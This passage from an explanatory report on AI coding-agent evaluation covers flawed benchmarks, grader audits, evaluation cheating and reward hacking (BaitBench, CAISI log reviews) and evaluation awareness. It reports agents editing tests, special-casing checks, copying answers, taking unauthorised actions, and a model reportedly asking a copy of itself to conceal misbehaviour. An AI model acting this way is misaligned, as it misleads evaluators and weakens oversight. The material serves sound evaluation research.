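The tasks are realistic and grading them needs no human labour. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions, so some tests rejected correct patches. Some issues were too vague, and some tests failed only because of the operating system or Python version.

OpenAI hired software engineers to deal with this. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new set as a more reliable measure. OpenAI also wanted to use it in its safety framework, which tracks whether models can do software work autonomously. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that only 5–10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

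By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, of three kinds:

- Narrow tests (35.5%) require details that the issue doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
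- Wide tests (18.8%) check for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three problems with a function in the maths library SymPy. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- Various other faults account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points.

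Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. To look for such knowledge more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the wording of some tasks or the code of the original fixes.

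These answers prove that all three models had seen at least some of the task descriptions and fixes in training, but they don't show how many points the models gained from it. They also show how contamination and a faulty grader can make each other worse. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes with its correct patch, while an equally able model that chooses another name fails. In the formula, s is higher for the contaminated model. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

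### Patches that pass and are still wrong

OpenAI's audit began with tasks that a model often failed, so it was much better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct patch, and report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) generated harder tests and found that about one in five "solved" patches was wrong. Of the errors, 46% were faulty logic that happened to pass the original tests. Another 29% were incomplete fixes that repaired the main case but missed related parts of the code. The rest came from confusing data types or mishandling boundary cases such as empty inputs. Generated tests can be too strict, so a few of the rejected patches may have been acceptable.

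A grader is very lenient even if only one in five of the patches it passes is bad. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and a fifth of those passes are bad, the tests accepted 16 bad patches. They rejected at most 20, so f, the share of bad patches that the tests accept, is at least 16/36, or 44%.

### The state of the successors

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and the best model at launch, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

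In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes another audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

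Some tests were again too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or misled the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case where the instruction asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests barely checked the requested feature. The engineers chose this weak checking as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI investigators chose it for only 4.1%.

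Lenient tests may be more common than either figure suggests. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 64.7% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it tried, a share similar to that for Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supplied an email address. OpenAI's filter flagged tasks using records of failed attempts, so it was probably more likely to catch strict tests than lenient ones.

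The scores also support this. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Its replacement was DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, and the order of the leading agents changed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. A buyer relying on the index could have chosen a different product after the switch.

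No single benchmark has replaced the two. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, on 484 tasks that work on its systems, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". Newer benchmarks each try to fix a different weakness:

- Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents short, natural requests. A "validation agent" follows experts' recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so a different function name need not cause a failure. It also scores the quality of the code. The risk is that each solution faces somewhat different tests, which could make s and f vary between agents.
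- Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which models are unlikely to have memorised. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. With only ten tasks, the standard error for other tasks of the same kind could be as large as 15 points, however many times each agent tries them.
- SWE-CoWork places agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues each know part of what the customer wants. As Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Someone who needs finished work should look at the second number.

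Developers also report scores on benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that private benchmarks should meet the same standard of disclosure as public ones. This seems right, since keeping the tasks secret protects against memorisation but doesn't make the tests correct.

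### Would the maintainers merge it?

A patch can fix the bug and still be unusable because, for example, it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR has twice compared test results with human review.

In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the tasks themselves.

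Four patches is a very small sample, and METR's own staff judged them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

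Maintainers are also imperfect graders, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. This is the grader-error formula solved for p, with s = 0.68 and f = 0. If maintainers also accept some bad patches, f is above 0 and the true rate is lower than the adjusted one.

Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so the same adjustment wouldn't suit every project. METR had assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked a few such patches, covering 27 issues, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one issue.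 With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 18%.

The gap also appears in the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. METR also found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant among only the models that led the field when released.

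Some rejections were for broken functionality, which means the tests had passed a bad fix. Others were for style or code quality, and whether those count as grader errors depends on the claim being tested. A patch that works but is badly written is a success if the claim is "the agent fixes the bug" but a failure if the claim is "the maintainers could merge the agent's work", so the same tests have a higher f for the second claim.

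The comparison doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

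### Auditing a grader

Before testing any agent, an evaluator can find many of these faults by giving the grader work whose correct verdict is already known, as in the web-shop example.

| What the evaluator submits | Correct verdict | A fault this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, several times | Pass | Tests that fail because of the environment or at random |
| Nothing | Fail | τ-bench's credit for idle agents |
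| The reference solution with one essential part removed | Fail | The forum tests that always supplied an email address |
| An answer that lists every possibility | Fail | Matching on any text that contains the right answer |
| A correct solution from someone who saw only the instruction | Pass | The tests that required the name `get_annotation` |

The deliberately wrong solutions should resemble the mistakes that agents make. *SWE-ABS* suggests two, a patch that handles only the example in the bug report and one that fixes a function but not the other places with the same error. For the last row, the evaluator needs at least one solution that solves the problem differently from the reference, because a copy of the reference with renamed variables would test very little. It also helps to go through the tests line by line and mark where the instruction asks for what each one checks. This would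 have exposed SymPy's two extra fixes.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, took unusual care over the first row. Their agents try to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and ecology. The researchers included a task only after they had reproduced the published result themselves, and for three benchmarks they first had to add missing training code. Two reviewers then rechecked every task. A separate agent computes the score by running the submitted work on data that the agent under test has not seen.

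Controls can't anticipate everything, so someone also has to read what agents did, in both passes and failures. Suppose an agent passes 220 of 500 tasks, a score of 44%. Experts read 50 randomly chosen passes and find 7 that should have failed (14%), then read 50 randomly chosen failures and find 2 that should have passed (4%). The estimated number of real successes is 220 × 0.86 + 280 × 0.04, or about 200, which puts the true success rate at about 40%. The grader passed an estimated 189 of the 200 real successes, so s is roughly 95%, and 31 of the 300 real failures, so f is roughly 10%.

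Samples of 50 give only a rough answer. The 95% range for the share of bad passes is about 7% to 26%, so bad work could account for 3 to 12 points of the score. The evaluator should also draw separate samples for each agent, since f can differ between agents.

When there are too many transcripts for people to read, a model can search them for suspicious passes, but the model needs its own controls. Zhong and colleagues tested their AI auditors on transcripts from a pilot study that contained known cheating. Auditors from three model families flagged every case, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs.

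After repairing a grader, the evaluator should run all the controls again and regrade every agent's saved work. Ganhotra recommends publishing what the audit found and removed, the tests' hidden requirements, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI published the results of both its SWE-bench audits but not the verdict on each task, so other developers can't simply drop the broken tasks and recalculate their scores.

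## Detecting agents that exploit or recognise the test

An agent can pass a test without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, calls this evaluation cheating and defines it as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the test works. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

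Agents do this in three main ways:

- Finding the answer, for example on the internet or in a file that the evaluator left behind.
- Changing or special-casing the check. The agent edits the tests, turns off a check, or writes code that works only on the tested inputs.
- Using a flaw in the scoring software, by producing the sign of success that the grader looks for without the work behind it.

An agent can find the answer in the test environment during a test, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. This differs from contamination, where the answer comes from training data.

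Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks encourages such behaviour, because training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Suppose trying to fix a difficult bug properly passes the tests in 10% of attempts, while writing code only to satisfy the tests passes in 60%. The second approach is rewarded six times as often, so the model learns to use it more. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents doing this in training.

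It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend among the frontier models it tested in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak tendency for models to exploit tests more when they reasoned longer.

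### What the instructions have to settle

An unexpected solution can be legitimate. In the web-shop example, an agent that replaces the order instead of editing it has still done what the customer asked. A shortcut that makes the task easier is permitted if the instructions allow it, such as installing a library that already provides most of the needed code, and forbidden if it breaks a stated rule.

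The same action can be permitted in one test and forbidden in another. A test of usefulness might let the agent look up a published fix, since a programmer at work would normally do so, but a test of whether the agent can work out the fix itself would not. The agent can learn which test it is taking only from the instructions.

A permitted shortcut can still make a score misleading. CAISI argues that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. But to test whether an agent can be trusted to follow rules, the evaluator must have stated them.

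CAISI found that its own instructions had failed to do this. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to produce a certain effect on a server by exploiting a given vulnerability. The instructions didn't say that the agent had to use that vulnerability, and some agents crashed the server instead. The instructions also forbade looking up additional information, although human researchers would normally examine the software's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new rules, which allow source code, forbid published analyses of the vulnerability, and fail any attempt that produces the effect without exploiting the given vulnerability.

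### An optional shortcut in BaitBench

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. The agent receives a table of training data and a public test set, and tries to improve a prediction program's score on the public set. The researchers also keep a hidden test set in which the shortcut doesn't work. There are three tasks:

- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target is a learnable part plus a fixed offset for that entity plus noise. The same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can average an entity's known targets instead of predicting from the features. The hidden set contains only new entities.
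- **Near-duplicates.** Rows in the public test set have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, which the agent can copy. The hidden set has no such copies.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't consistently beat 50%.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs across three dataset sizes and ten variants of each task. In half the runs, the agents were told only to get the best score, while in the rest they were also given a rule against leakage, duplicates and entity overlap. Two model judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking, meaning they scored well without achieving the real aim.

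| Agent's model | Reward hacking, no rule | Reward hacking, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

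The evidence that public scores were inflated is strong. On the two prediction tasks, the median error of solutions classed as reward hacking was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 for the others. There is weaker evidence that agents knowingly broke rules, because without the added rule, the instructions were to get the lowest error and didn't forbid using an entity's past values. A shop predicting what its regular customers will spend, for example, should use their past spending. So many of the solutions in the first column are permitted shortcuts, and the second column is a better guide to forbidden ones.

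The no-signal task has the opposite problem. Agents often used the public test labels to choose between models, which the instructions forbade under both conditions. The judges counted this as reward hacking only if it affected the submitted solution, so the rate on this task was only 16.3%, compared with 82.5% for entity overlap and 72.5% for near-duplicates.

Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their reward-hacking runs, but they often described it as a good strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a success in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs but submitted the solution anyway. The added rule lowered the overall reward-hacking rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Clear rules are needed to decide what counts as cheating, but they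 don't reliably prevent it.

### What NIST found in its old test logs

Researchers at NIST's CAISI looked for cheating in ordinary evaluations, without planting any shortcuts. They searched old logs with a model-based tool, and people checked every case of successful cheating that they reported.

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret text, called a flag, by hacking) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
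| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or added code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. All five cases of removed checks or test-specific code came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so they raised its score by about 1 percentage point. A buyer choosing between two close models would care more about that figure than the 0.2%.

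The table leaves out failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited SWE-bench's test files, but the software restores those files before grading. The low rates are therefore partly due to good defences and don't show that agents rarely try. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

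### How to score a run that cheated

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 and fails 30 without cheating, and passes the other 20 by cheating. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. With the loophole closed, the agent would probably have scored between the two, since it might have solved some of the 20 honestly. Discarding those 20 tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, but this assumes that they were no harder than the rest, and agents may well cheat most on the tasks they can't solve.

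This choice made one major evaluation almost useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
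| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on long-term trends to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An evaluator with more time could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

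### Defences and their costs

Grading in a separate environment is the most thorough defence. In a pilot for their study of machine learning for science, Zhong and colleagues let agents work in the original research code and report their own scores. They found severe gaming in 5 of 12 tasks. Some agents reported results on a favourable part of the test set, some used test data to choose a model, and others changed the metric or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. In the main study, a separate agent scored the work on hidden data, and auditors flagged none of the runs.

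The main study used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same models that reward-hacked in 50–76% of their BaitBench runs. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model in a particular test, not to the model in general. The improvement over the pilot can't be attributed to separation alone, because the researchers had also repaired the tasks' data splits and evaluation scripts.

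This protection required a lot of human work for every task. It also required the agent to save a working model for someone else to score, and Gemini did so on its first run for only 13 of the 20 benchmarks. The researchers reran the other seven until it succeeded, which they say probably inflated its result.

Hidden tests take less work. They catch code written only for the visible tests if they use different inputs. But someone has to write them, keep them secret and check that they match the instructions.

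Restricting internet access prevents agents from looking up answers, but it also removes legitimate help. The agents in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows package installation and a few approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. A team measuring the most a model can do may need to allow more access, which carries risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents with open internet access taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

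CAISI first has models review transcripts using criteria that flag too much, then has people sort the results, and then refines the criteria. The models became more reliable once they had the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The main drawback is the time this takes, and AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for careful checking. Asking the agent about its behaviour is a poor substitute, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

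### How well automated reviewers agree with people

The auditors that Zhong and colleagues used caught all the known cheating in the pilot and agreed with people about clean runs, but both samples were small. People checked only 15 of the clean reports. The known cheating came from five runs, so an auditor that catches half of such cases could have caught all five by luck. The cheating was also severe enough for people to have found it already. Three auditors also reviewed 40 runs from the main study. All 120 verdicts were "clean", so the auditors would have agreed just as well if they never flagged anything.

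BaitBench gives a better test of agreement between judges because it has many runs with reward hacking and many without. Prasad and colleagues report that their two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a κ of 0.87. κ fell to 0.52 on the no-signal task, where it was hard to distinguish reading the labels from exploiting them. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, classed 59.5% of runs as reward hacking, close to the original 57.1%.

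When cheating is rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It flags about 29 runs, and only 9 of those involve cheating. The flags are still useful, because people can read 29 transcripts far more easily than 1,000. But it would be wrong to publish the share of runs flagged, 2.9%, as the cheating rate, because the true rate is 1%.

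### Comparing test and deployment transcripts

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can also undermine a test. Safety tests support claims about deployment only if the model would behave the same way there, but a model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more harmful requests than it would in deployment.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined this problem while testing whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. Their simulator builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which another model plays the user and invents the results of tool calls. A model might notice the test because the simulated environment looks fake or because the task itself is suspicious. To separate these causes, the researchers:

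1. collected real transcripts of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent;
2. had a model summarise the task in each transcript;
3. ran the same tasks in the simulator, producing test transcripts of ordinary work;
4. ran the sabotage scenarios in the simulator too;
5. showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test, or showed them one transcript and asked whether it was.

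On ordinary tasks, the three Claude models had trouble telling the simulated environment from real use, so the simulation was fairly convincing. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time in the side-by-side comparison, and most did worse than chance. All three still judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, often because the situations were so sensitive and high-stakes.

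All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. The judging model might have picked up on differences in writing style, so the 62% may not measure realism alone.

Across the sabotage scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

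The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. A model grader flagged some runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. This is some evidence that the models would not sabotage such research, but they could have behaved well only because they suspected a test. Suspicion caused by the task matters less if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because it would then behave the same way there as in the test.

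### Recognising a test and behaving differently

Claims about evaluation awareness need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can recognise a test | It tells tests from real use when both have the same format |
| It behaves differently in tests | Its behaviour changes when only the cue that this is a test changes |
| Recognition causes the difference | Adding or removing the recognition, with the request unchanged, changes the behaviour |

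A model can easily seem to recognise a test when it is only recognising the format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on labelled conversations. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts that combined benchmark and casual formats with test and deployment purposes. The best score fell to 0.622, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had mostly been recognising the layout of benchmark questions.

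To test behaviour, they gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those that said the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the average result doesn't show that models behave more safely when they expect a test. Some individual models did change a lot.

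A model's behaviour also depends on the kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it mentioned a test of its boundaries. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had contained none shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases, which is evidence that the remarks influence compliance. A single awareness rate can therefore combine suspicions that have opposite effects on behaviour.

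*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made a similar intervention on models whose prompts had led them to underperform. Replacing their reasoning about the test with clean reasoning restored the correct answer in 99.3% of 2,419 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because clean reasoning may lead to the right answer by itself.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning, one model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and another used them 65.3 points more often.

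### What developers and outside testers reported

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in Anthropic's own audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of cases, up from 1–3% for earlier models. Anthropic also suppressed internal features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the testing organisation Apollo Research. This suggests, more strongly than a count of remarks does, that awareness had been improving the model's measured behaviour, though suppressing the features may also have had other effects.

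Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem has grown. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic's later Mythos model reportedly acted on its awareness of being tested without any sign of this in its written reasoning, so counting remarks about testing would have missed it.

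METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour. If a future model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says tests before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

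## Checking agent scores against real work and use

An agent can pass a sound test without cheating and still do work that nobody would pay for. To find out whether a score predicts what people care about, an evaluator has to compare it with evidence from outside the test. Other tests of the same ability are the easiest comparison, but they may share the first test's faults. Experts can judge finished work, though they rarely see what happens when somebody relies on it. A controlled trial measures the effect on users but can take months. Deployment records cover real requests but exist only once people are using the agent.

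### Agreement with other tests

Tests may agree only because of model size, and this may be true of the capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate ability from size using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. These parts are multiple-choice tests of skills such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects.

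Kearns used a latent-factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few abilities that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists use such models to study intelligence and personality. In this version, size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores:

- ability = w × log(number of parameters) + a part that size doesn't explain
- adjusted score = sum of (loading × ability) over all the abilities + error

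A loading measures how much a test depends on an ability. The adjustment accounts for guessing and the ceiling at 100%, and the error term accounts for faults such as wrong answer keys.

An ordinary latent-factor model of the same data had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared and rose with model size. The new model had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for counting and simple parsing, the second for sarcasm and common-sense judgements, and the third for keeping track of changes over several steps.

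Kearns concludes that the single "general ability" reported in earlier research is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but the evidence is mixed. A version of the analysis that used adjusted scores but no information about size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors also still rose with size.

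Kearns then left out each test in turn and used the others to predict how the top-scoring fifth of models would do on it. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that also derives abilities from scores, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single test. A model's scores on other tests clearly predict its performance better than its size does, but the new method may be no better than the existing one at using them.

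A model like this can show which tests belong together, but not that any of them predicts useful work, because all 19 are short multiple-choice tests.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both compare an agent's finished work with a professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) had professionals write GDPval's tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) built RLI mostly from samples of past projects, which they bought from freelancers along with the client's brief and files. The latest scores below come from Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*) and Scale Labs' leaderboard.

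| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work, 10 of them public |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Trained evaluators and subject experts, by majority vote of three |
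| Success | The expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| First best score (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

The leading RLI scores, 21.25% for Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, differ by one project out of 240 (51 versus 50). Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points as an estimate of performance on new projects of the same kind, so this difference is no reason to prefer either model.

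A manager who saw only the GDPval results might expect AI to take over most office work soon, while one who saw only the first RLI results might have ignored AI. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work the two benchmarks test. RLI includes only projects whose output evaluators can inspect in a web viewer. This rules out back-end programming, which agents do well, and leaves a lot of video, design and 3D modelling, which they do less well. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing.

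GDPval and RLI also differ in their standard of success. A GDPval judge chooses between two pieces of work, so an AI's report can win despite a serious error if the professional's report is worse. RLI evaluators also judge whether a client would accept the work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators rated 45.6% of the failures in early runs as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Some projects had both faults.

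Task length seems to affect agents' scores less than one might expect. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken a professional, agents did no worse on the longer ones. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, has tasks that take bankers, consultants and lawyers about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. Each task comes with many irrelevant files, as office work often does, although the benchmark's designers also used language models to make the tasks harder.

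Part of the rise in RLI scores comes from better conditions for the agents. Brand and Burnham report that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little suitable software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in this set-up. The July results compare new models in this set-up with older models' earlier scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the models.

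Both benchmarks still leave out a large part of most jobs. Each gives the agent everything it needs in a single request, so it never has to question a colleague or find a company policy. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, performance fell. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents earned near-perfect scores, people would delegate tasks to them and check the results, as programmers now do, rather than automate whole jobs.

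### How far to trust the experts, and their replacements

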